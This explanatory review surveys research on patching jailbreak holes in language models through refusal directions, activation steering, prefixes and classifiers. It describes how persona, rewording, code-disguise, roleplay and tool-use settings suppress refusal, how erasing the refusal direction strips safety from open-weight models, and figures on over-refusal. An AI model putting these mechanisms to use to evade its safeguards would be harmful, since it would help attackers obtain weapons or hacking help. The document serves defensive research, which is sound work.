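# Can Behavioral Holes in Language Models Be Patched Without Retraining the Whole Model?

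## What is a behavioral hole, and what would count as patching it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer system. A behavioral hole is a kind of input on which a model still does what its training was supposed to prevent. A patch is a change that targets one such failure and leaves all or most of the model unchanged. The word comes from software, where a vendor can correct a faulty line of code and ship the correction between releases, but a language model has no such line to correct because of how it computes.

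### How a model computes, and how it learns to refuse

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, describes how a language model processes text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to more than 100 in large ones. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "deposited money." A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately.

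Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in compact form, here with simpler symbols:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Layer ℓ adds an attention contribution a(ℓ) and a feed-forward contribution f(ℓ) to the vector from the previous layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

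A model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. They are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights while processing a particular input, and they make up the residual stream. An engineer can change either kind. Because every layer adds to the stream, a vector the engineer adds halfway through the model carries through to later layers.

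Developers first train a language model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues a request as it would any other text. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, starting with instructions paired with good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second network learns to score responses by predicting those rankings, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. If people prefer responses that refuse a dangerous request, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

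So refusal is a learned tendency, not a rule the model looks up, although researchers have identified directions in the activations that affect it. This tendency can fail on inputs unlike the training examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Barolo notes that they sometimes reject legitimate scholarly questions because those questions look like dangerous ones.

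### Jailbreaks, and holes that need none

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Each model received 264 harmful prompts in eleven categories, first plainly and then in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. Since the models responded unsafely to about one plain prompt in nine, a behavioral hole can exist even without a jailbreak.

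Holes also differ in how much harmful behavior they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock only things that the safeguards block out of caution, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety research group FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains of weapons and hacking. In July 2026, the researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of four leading models. They found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that some companies have much more patching left to do than others.

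To repair a hole, a developer needs a case in which the model has failed. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) therefore define a patchable failure in *PatchBench* as a prompt with clearly harmful intent paired with an answer from the model that gives usable help. They gave 15,314 prompts to eight open models, filtered the 122,512 answers down to 6,380 candidates, and kept the 50 most serious for each model after reading them by hand. In the final set, 241 prompts appear for only one model and 68 for two or more. This suggests that most holes are specific to one model, though the cutoff of 50 probably exaggerates the pattern, because a prompt can succeed against a second model without making that model's list.

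### Why developers want a patch

The obvious remedy is to train the model again on data that includes examples of the failure. Developers routinely do this, and call it adversarial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, since developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it and attackers keep finding new ones.

Retraining the model for every hole would be expensive and slow. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, by the same report's estimate. Nobody would repeat all of that for one jailbreak, but even a new round of safety training requires data, computing power and lengthy checks. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that major versions are usually six months to a year apart, and users meanwhile run a model with a known hole.

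Training also changes weights that other behavior depends on, so it may disrupt behavior that worked. A new version can close one hole and leave others open or widen them. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the counts in the other four domains were similar or higher. The comparison does not show what changed in training, but it is a reason not to simply wait for the next release.

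### The range of repairs

The candidates differ in what they change.

| What changes | Repair | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Written instruction or learned prefix | Text or trained vectors sit ahead of the user's prompt |
| Activations | Activation steering | Software adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs |
| A few weights | Weight editing | An engineer calculates a small change to selected weights |
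| A larger share of the weights | Short training run, including unlearning | Further training suppresses a behavior or removes knowledge |
| Nothing inside the model | Safety classifier | A separate, smaller model blocks or reroutes harmful requests and answers |
| The whole model | Retraining | The developer repeats much of the training; this is the alternative to a patch |

The terminology is not settled. For example, Canesse and colleagues use "activation patching" to mean repairs by steering, but the phrase usually means a technique for studying how a model works.

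A patch can be as small as a learned prefix. Arif and colleagues trained 50 vectors that enter the model as if they were 50 extra tokens at the start of the prompt. They collected responses from the faulty model and from a safer one, then adjusted only the prefix until the faulty model favored the safer model's responses. On Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prefix contained 0.2 million numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and cut measured toxicity by 69%. A LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices attached to the model's layers, cut toxicity by 73% with 40 million numbers. A written instruction to produce safe responses had little effect. The prefix method requires a safer model to imitate.

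Companies also patch holes from outside the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it trained a new classifier to block a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

### Two kinds of attacker

Whether any of these repairs is good enough depends on what the attacker can access. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who, like anyone using a chatbot over the internet, controls only the prompt and has no access to the weights, the developer's standing instructions or the model's internals. Such an attacker faces the whole system, with every filter, prefix and steering vector in place, and the developer can watch for repeated attempts and change the defense quickly.

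Someone who holds the weights decides what to run, so an attacker can leave out a safety classifier, which is a separate program, or a learned prefix or steering vector that the developer's software adds while the model runs. A change to the weights is included in the download, but the attacker can train the model further and may undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that a developer cannot make users adopt a corrected version. Better patching techniques would not change this, and an attacker who kept the old copy would still have a model with the hole.

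The line between the two positions is somewhat blurred. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, so those customers have limited power to change it. A closed model could also become open if someone stole its weights, although according to the report, no confirmed case was publicly known as of December 2025.

### Measuring a repair

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. It needs to be paired with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

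Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless requests on the same subjects. The model gives a harmful answer to 30 of the jailbreak prompts and refuses 2 of the harmless requests, so its attack success rate is 30% and its over-refusal rate is 2%. Patch A changes these rates to 6% and 4%, while Patch B changes them to 1% and 40%. Patch B is better if judged by attack success rate alone, but it mainly works by stopping the model from discussing the subject. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, which is why Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe."

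The number of tries also matters. If a jailbreak works 6% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker with ten tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. A study that counts single tries would therefore report 6%, while a study of the same model that counts any success within ten tries would report about 46%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes such choices from a second problem, the accuracy of the evaluator, which is often another language model. The evaluators that Maple and colleagues used tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

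The test prompts can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, arguing that the supposedly harmful prompts were not really harmful. Success rates from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable. Comparing rates before and after a patch, using the same prompts and evaluator, is much more reliable.

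### Four tests for a patch

1. Does the patch close the reported hole and its close variants? Timm and colleagues expect published jailbreaks to work poorly word for word, because companies block the exact prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works in a new wording. Canesse and colleagues check for this by generating 19 variants of each harmful prompt, among them paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and misspellings.

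2. Does it spare harmless requests? The requests most at risk are those that resemble the hole. For each failure Canesse and colleagues write five harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful one and five that reuse its alarming words for an innocent purpose.

3. Does it hold against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense? A fixed list of known jailbreaks cannot settle this. Arif and colleagues did run adaptive attacks on their prefix and found that the patched model resisted about as well as the safer model it imitated, but they leave stronger attacks as an open question.

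4. Does it survive changes to the model? An attacker may retrain the model on purpose, a customer may fine-tune it for ordinary reasons, and the developer may just add another patch. Arif and colleagues tried the last of these with one prefix against toxic language and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone had brought the rate of toxic output from 100% down to 43% on a deliberately difficult set of prompts. Further training of that prefix against bias, with toxicity examples mixed in, let the rate climb to 58%, and averaging the two separate prefixes sent it back to 100%.

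## What happens inside a model when it refuses, and when a jailbreak works?

The most studied candidate target for a patch inside the model is a direction in the model's activations along which refused prompts differ from answered ones. Researchers can measure, strengthen and erase this direction, and they have used it to find out what jailbreaks change.

### The refusal direction

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. For each prompt, the researcher records the residual stream at the same layer and position, usually just before the answer begins. Averaging each set of recordings gives two mean vectors, and subtracting one from the other gives the refusal direction:

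r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Researchers call this method difference-in-means. If the two sets of prompts are otherwise similar, differences in topic or length mostly cancel out in the averages, leaving what the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. To find how far a new prompt lies along the direction, the researcher projects its activation x onto r:

p(x) = (x · r) / ‖r‖

Here x · r is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of x and r and adding the results, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. The projection p(x) is a single number.

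In a toy model whose activations contain only two numbers, harmful prompts might average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the projection of any prompt is its first number. If the model refuses when the projection exceeds 2.5, halfway between the two averages, it refuses a typical harmful prompt, at 4, and answers a typical harmless one, at 1.

A jailbreak at (1.5, 3) has harmful content, but its projection is only 1.5, so the model answers it. The model also answers a harmless chemistry question at (1.8, 1). Lowering the threshold to 1.4 would catch the jailbreak, but it would also block the chemistry question, whose projection is 1.8. The second number distinguishes the two prompts, but the refusal direction ignores it because that number is 1 in both averages. Real models have no explicit threshold like this, but they can fail in the same way.

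### Two causal tests

A difference in activations between refused and answered prompts could be a by-product of refusal that has no effect on it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the activations in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then used 32 more of each to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behavior least.

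The first test added the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second test erased the direction while the models processed 100 harmful instructions. They had previously refused nearly all of these, but now refused far fewer. In the toy model, adding (3, 0) moves a harmless prompt from (1, 1) to (4, 1), past the threshold. Erasing the direction sets every prompt's projection to 0, so the model refuses nothing.

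The effect varied by model. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, erasing the direction raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B, but only from 0% to 22.6% in Llama-2 7B, where the developer's standing instructions seem to have kept many refusals in place. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Refusal therefore seems largely separable from a model's other abilities, which helps both people trying to repair it and people trying to strip it from an open-weight model.

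Arditi and colleagues also studied one jailbreak, a string that gets Qwen 1.8B to answer harmful requests when appended to them. With the string appended, the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they do for harmless prompts. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The attention steps that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted from the harmful request to the string. This matches the toy jailbreak, where harmful content has a low projection, though the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

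### Is refusal really one direction?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that it is not. Instead of averaging activations, they searched directly for directions that pass both causal tests, and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts:

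λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

In two dimensions, a cone is the wedge between two arrows. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones of up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as the cone gained dimensions.

Several refusal directions could still be part of one mechanism. The basic directions in a cone are perpendicular, so erasing one doesn't change the projection onto another at that point in the model. But later layers mix them, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other there. They therefore looked for directions that meet a stricter condition, that erasing either of two leaves the other equally strong at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these independent directions at once suppressed refusal further,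 which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms. Prompt text designed to suppress one of them jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so a patch that strengthens only the standard refusal direction could miss this kind of jailbreak.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice, and of questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

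Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The researchers built a test set on which each unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. When they added any one of the directions to Gemma-2-9B at full strength, it refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. At lower strengths, the two rates also rose together. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as moral objections or short expressions of confusion. Picking a different direction from this list would therefore probably not help a developer reduce over-refusal.

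Erasing the directions gave a different result. In Gemma, erasing a direction computed from one kind of refusal ended at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed test set, while erasing one computed from all 11 kinds ended 81.1%. This fits the idea that the kinds of refusal share a core but also have separate parts. It may also explain why a single direction worked so well for Arditi and colleagues. They took their harmful prompts from four datasets, so their direction may have captured mostly the core.

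The core also carries over between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Erasing a direction computed from English prompts made models answer a much larger share of harmful requests in all of these languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

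Even if the refusal direction is the same across languages, a model can answer far more harmful prompts in some languages than in others. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the positions of the prompts' internal representations. Outside English, the harmful and harmless prompts they plotted lay closer together, and the harmful prompts that got answers fell between the two groups. In the toy model, this corresponds to harmful prompts that have not moved far enough along the arrow. A patch computed in English could therefore help in other languages, but with less margin for error. Adding a refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B cut the share of harmful prompts it answered to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba the English direction only reduced it from 58% to 28%.

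*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers a possible reason why refusal depends on so few directions in a model's activations. In a model with one billion weights, the researchers traced the refusal direction to the first words of the refusals in its training data. When those refusals mostly open with the same few words, training changes the activations in only a few directions, which makes refusal easier to suppress. More varied openings can spread the change across more directions, but the study concludes that variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defense.

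### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

The difference-in-means formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, but a model also refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. The result could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

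Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model answered them. Chat software then adds a few marker tokens to show that the answer comes next. At the last of these, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that it answered sat among the harmless ones. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

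Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The model usually answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed that answer to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction generally did not change it.

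A commenter on the LessWrong post about *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer to the question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal in this test. The reply conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words associated with refusing. The main result still holds, since only the harmfulness direction changed the answer, but the objection is a reason to be careful about calling the refusal direction a decision to refuse.

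### What different jailbreaks suppress

Researchers can measure whether a jailbreak weakens the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal, or both. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it examined. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most, which included requests phrased as poems, were not the most successful, so something else must also affect whether a jailbreak succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced only the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal strong.

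These results are compatible if different jailbreaks work in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three types on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns the model a persona | Strong | Suppressed |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Strong |
| Disguises the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

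The middle row does not fit the simple threshold account well, because the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway. For the persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals returned strongly after the model had started to answer, but it continued to comply. For the code jailbreak, the signals recovered only moderately.

Roleplay jailbreaks show where the first type breaks down. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests inside four fictional or professional scenarios and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Refusal rates fell from a range of 41.0% to 99.4% to a range of 0% to 10.4%, depending on the model and the set of requests. When a scenario overcame a refusal, the request still registered as harmful, but little of that signal reached the point where the model starts to respond. The difference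 between harmful and harmless prompts kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% where the answer begins.

### Refusal is weaker when the model can use tools

A model can also comply with an undisguised harmful request simply because it has tools. Many models now act as agents that can send a message or change a file by issuing a structured command. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and in a setting where the model could carry them out. All eight refused less often when they could carry out the requests. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B's from 93.5% to 78.0%. Part of the drop appeared when the prompt only listed the tools and told the model to reply in ordinary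 prose.

The harmfulness signal was still present in the tool setting, where a direction computed from conversations ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the signal had to be stronger before the model refused. In the toy model, this is like raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5. The model would still refuse the average harmful prompt, at 4, but would now answer one at 3.

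The tool-use refusals that remained were also more fragile. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and gradually weakened its refusal direction. Refusal of tool use broke under smaller interventions than refusal in conversation. They call this evidence suggestive, because the same intervention may affect one setting more than the other. To avoid that problem, they also ran an automated search for prompt changes that would break refusals, with the same search budget in each setting. For Llama-3.1-70B, the search broke every refusal of tool use and none of the refusals in conversation. For Gemma-4-12B, it broke 20% of the tool-use refusals and none in conversation. The researchers scored the two settings differently and could not match their wording exactly, so part of the gap in refusal rates may come from the method.

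A patched model can therefore pass every test in conversation and still comply with the same request when acting as an agent. A vector computed from conversations may also fit the tool setting poorly, since the harmfulness directions in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71.

### Where a patch could act

Jailbreaks that leave the harmfulness signal intact should be the easiest to repair, because a patch can use that signal, for example by reading it directly and blocking the request regardless of the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that works this way. It identified 75% of the harmful requests that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

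Another option is to restore the refusal signal where the answer begins. When Chowdhury and colleagues added back what roleplay had removed, refusal rose to 100% in the best settings, although they tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the correction. In later tests on new requests, however, reversing the effect of the fictional scenario raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

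A patch could also link the two signals, so that either one leads to refusal. Chua and colleagues did this by briefly training a small set of added weights. The training covered both the prompt and the first part of the answer, where the harmfulness signal often returns. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and over-refusal on one benchmark fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. The improvement varied widely between jailbreaks. The rewording jailbreak's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, but the code jailbreak's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Before the answer begins, the code jailbreak looks almost harmless on both measures, so the patch has little to strengthen.

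The search for something to repair can fail for a similar reason. Many methods look for features (recognizable patterns in the activations) that are active while the model processes a jailbreak. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) points out that these methods miss safety features the jailbreak has switched off, and proposes a way to score those too.

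## Can steering a model's activations close a jailbreak?

Activation steering changes a model's residual stream as it runs, without changing its weights. On open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best methods have raised the share of known jailbreaks that fail from less than half to more than 90%. The difficulty is that steering toward refusal also affects harmless requests, so most of the research is about when to steer and how strongly.

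### Adding the refusal direction to every input

The simplest rule adds the same vector to every activation:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, r is the refusal direction for that layer, and λ sets the strength. The software applies the rule to every prompt.

In the toy model, the jailbreak sits at (1.5, 3), the harmless chemistry question sits at (1.8, 1), and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 2.5. Adding 1.5 along the refusal direction moves the jailbreak to (3, 3), so the model refuses it. But this also moves the chemistry question to (3.3, 1), so the model refuses that too. Any push strong enough to block the jailbreak also blocks the chemistry question, because the jailbreak crosses the threshold only when the push exceeds 1.0, while the chemistry question crosses it at anything above 0.7.

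Real models show the same problem. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions, including role-play, ciphers and text found by automated search. With the refusal direction added to every input, the models resisted 99% to 100% of the jailbreaks but became nearly useless. The share of questions that Llama answered on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%.

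Weaker steering would do less damage but also stop fewer jailbreaks. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together, which suggests that no single strength avoids this trade-off.

One method, called Surgical, removes the part of the refusal direction associated with mistaken refusals and adds the rest to the model's activations on every input. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of jailbreaks that Qwen resisted from 20.6% to 80.3%, but the share of XSTest questions that Qwen answered still fell from 97.2% to 72.0%.

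### Adding it only when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch in front of the vector. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which represents the kind of prompt that should trigger a refusal:

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v, where s = cos(h, projection of h onto c)

The vector v induces refusal, and α is its strength. The projection of h onto c is the part of h that lies along c, and s is the cosine similarity between h and that part. The function f is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so v is applied either at full strength or not at all. At some layers, s is lower for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so f is instead 1 when s is below the threshold.

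To compute v, the researchers combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of typical response openings, one refusing and one complying. Both sides use the same instructions, so v mostly reflects refusal rather than topic. For c, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories with randomly chosen harmless instructions. An automated search then picked the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups.

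In a test on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones, CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful requests but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. In a Qwen 1.5 chat model, it raised refusal of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7%. A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse one so that the model answers only health questions.

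However, these were plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak is harder to catch because, by the gate's measure, it may not resemble a plain harmful request. In the toy model, subtracting the plain harmless prompts at (1, 1) from the plain harmful ones at (4, 1) gives (3, 0), which is the refusal direction again. Along that direction, the chemistry question scores as more harmful than the jailbreak.

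A gate that separates the two prompts has to depend on the second number, which is 3 for the jailbreak and 1 for the chemistry question. Suppose the gate adds 1.5 along the refusal direction only when the second number exceeds 2. The jailbreak then moves to (3, 3) and the model refuses it, while the chemistry question stays at (1.8, 1) and the model answers it.

Three groups have since tested CAST against jailbreaks while proposing their own methods: Sheng and colleagues; Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*; and Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*. Their results differ widely.

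| Test | Model | Jailbreaks resisted, before and after CAST | Mathematics score (GSM8K), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 42.0% | Not tested |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 67.3% | 96% → 0% |
| Luo, Wei and Zhao | Gemma3-4B | 44.0% → 98.6% | 84.7% → 24.7% |
| Luo, Wei and Zhao | Phi4-mini | 66.4% → 97.6% | 89.3% → 89.0% |

In the first test the gate seems to have missed most of the jailbreaks, and in the second it apparently mistook mathematics problems for harmful requests. The groups used different sets of jailbreaks, which explains some of the difference in results, but the choice of condition vector and threshold probably also matters. None of the groups had much reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. The Phi4-mini result shows that such a gate can work against jailbreaks without hurting performance on mathematics,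 at least on some models.

Luo, Wei and Zhao argue that the residual stream is a poor signal for a gate because it mixes contributions from every earlier layer with information from earlier tokens. Their gate uses only what one layer's feed-forward step adds. It averages this contribution over the whole prompt, keeps the few dimensions along which prompts vary most, and compares the result with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt is closer to the harmful average by a set margin, the software adds the refusal direction.

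With this gate, Gemma3-4B resisted 97.4% of jailbreaks of five kinds, up from 44.0%, while its mathematics score fell only from 84.7% to 84.3%. Qwen3-8B's resistance rose from 44.0% to 98.0%. The share of XSTest questions answered fell by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points across three models. An accurate gate also lets a developer steer more strongly, since most harmless prompts are not steered at all. This helps because some jailbreaks require stronger steering than others. On Qwen3-8B, one of the five kinds needed at least twice the strength that was enough for another.

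### Fitting the strength to the input

Zhao, Guo and colleagues calculate a steering strength for each prompt, instead of using a gate that is either open or closed. The calculation uses two directions. The rejection direction is the difference in activations between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmless and harmful prompts, using only prompts that the model answers, so it should reflect harmfulness and not refusal.

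This is a way to find the missing number in the toy model. The jailbreak at (1.5, 3) is a harmful prompt that the model answers, and a typical harmless prompt is at (1, 1). They differ by 0.5 in the first number and 2 in the second, so most of the difference is in the second number.

The rule in AdaSteer, as they call the method, is:

h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

The vector v₁ pushes toward refusal. The vector v₂ is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, and it cancels that push when the prompt is harmless. The positions p₁ and p₂ measure how far the prompt lies along the rejection and harmfulness directions. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit for each model.

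To fit the first pair of constants, they took harmful prompts that the model answered and steered it at different strengths until it refused. The strength needed rose almost linearly with a prompt's distance from refusal. For harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused, they measured how much cancellation was needed to get an answer. Finally, they adjusted the constants on a small set of jailbreaks that did not overlap with the test set.

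Measurements from Llama-3.1-8B show why one direction is not enough. Along the rejection direction, the seven kinds of jailbreak had average positions between −75 and −26, and the averages for three sets of harmless prompts fell within that range, between −51 and −41. Along the harmfulness direction, the jailbreaks averaged between −26 and −13 and the harmless prompts between 6 and 18, with no overlap.

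Steering raised the share of jailbreaks resisted from 41.4% to 91.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 30.3% to 85.9% in Gemma-2-9B, and to 91.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. On two sets of harmless questions that sound alarming, Llama and Gemma answered slightly more than before, while Qwen's share fell from 95.0% to 91.1%. The rule's second direction, harmfulness, mainly prevents over-refusal. When the researchers removed it, Llama resisted about as many jailbreaks but answered only 74.4% of those harmless questions, down from 97.8%. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, but the researchers did not try it on models with 30 billion or more.

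### A map that ignores harmless inputs

Sheng and colleagues use neither a gate nor a fixed vector. Their method, AlphaSteer, multiplies each activation by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

The aim is to keep Δh almost zero for harmless prompts and make it almost equal to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The first part relies on the null space, an idea from linear algebra.

The activations recorded from thousands of harmless prompts have large components along some directions and hardly any along others. The directions along which they have no component form their null space. If the columns of H are the harmless activations, the null space is the set of all vectors x for which xᵀH = 0. A matrix that acts only on components in the null space gives zero for every harmless activation.

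The toy model has no unused direction, because harmless prompts at (1, 1) and (1.8, 1) already cover both dimensions. So suppose activations have a third number, which is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for the jailbreak, and that Δ multiplies this number by 0.75 and puts the result in the first position. With λ at 1, steering adds 1.5 to the jailbreak's first number, which moves it from (1.5, 3, 2) to (3, 3, 2), and the model refuses it. The chemistry question at (1.8, 1, 0) doesn't move. If a jailbreak also had 0 as its third number, Δ wouldn't move it either, and the jailbreak would still work.

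Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so there is more room, but few directions are completely unused. AlphaSteer therefore treats the least used ones as if they were empty, and its effect on harmless prompts is small instead of exactly zero. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of an activation in this approximate null space. The method sets Δ = MP and chooses M to minimize:

‖MPH₂ − R‖ + α‖MP‖

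The columns of H₂ are recorded activations from harmful prompts, and every column of R is a copy of the refusal direction. The first term is small when the map turns harmful activations into the refusal direction. The second term keeps the map's entries small so that the map does not fit the recorded examples too closely. The problem has an exact solution, so the researchers can calculate M directly without training the model.

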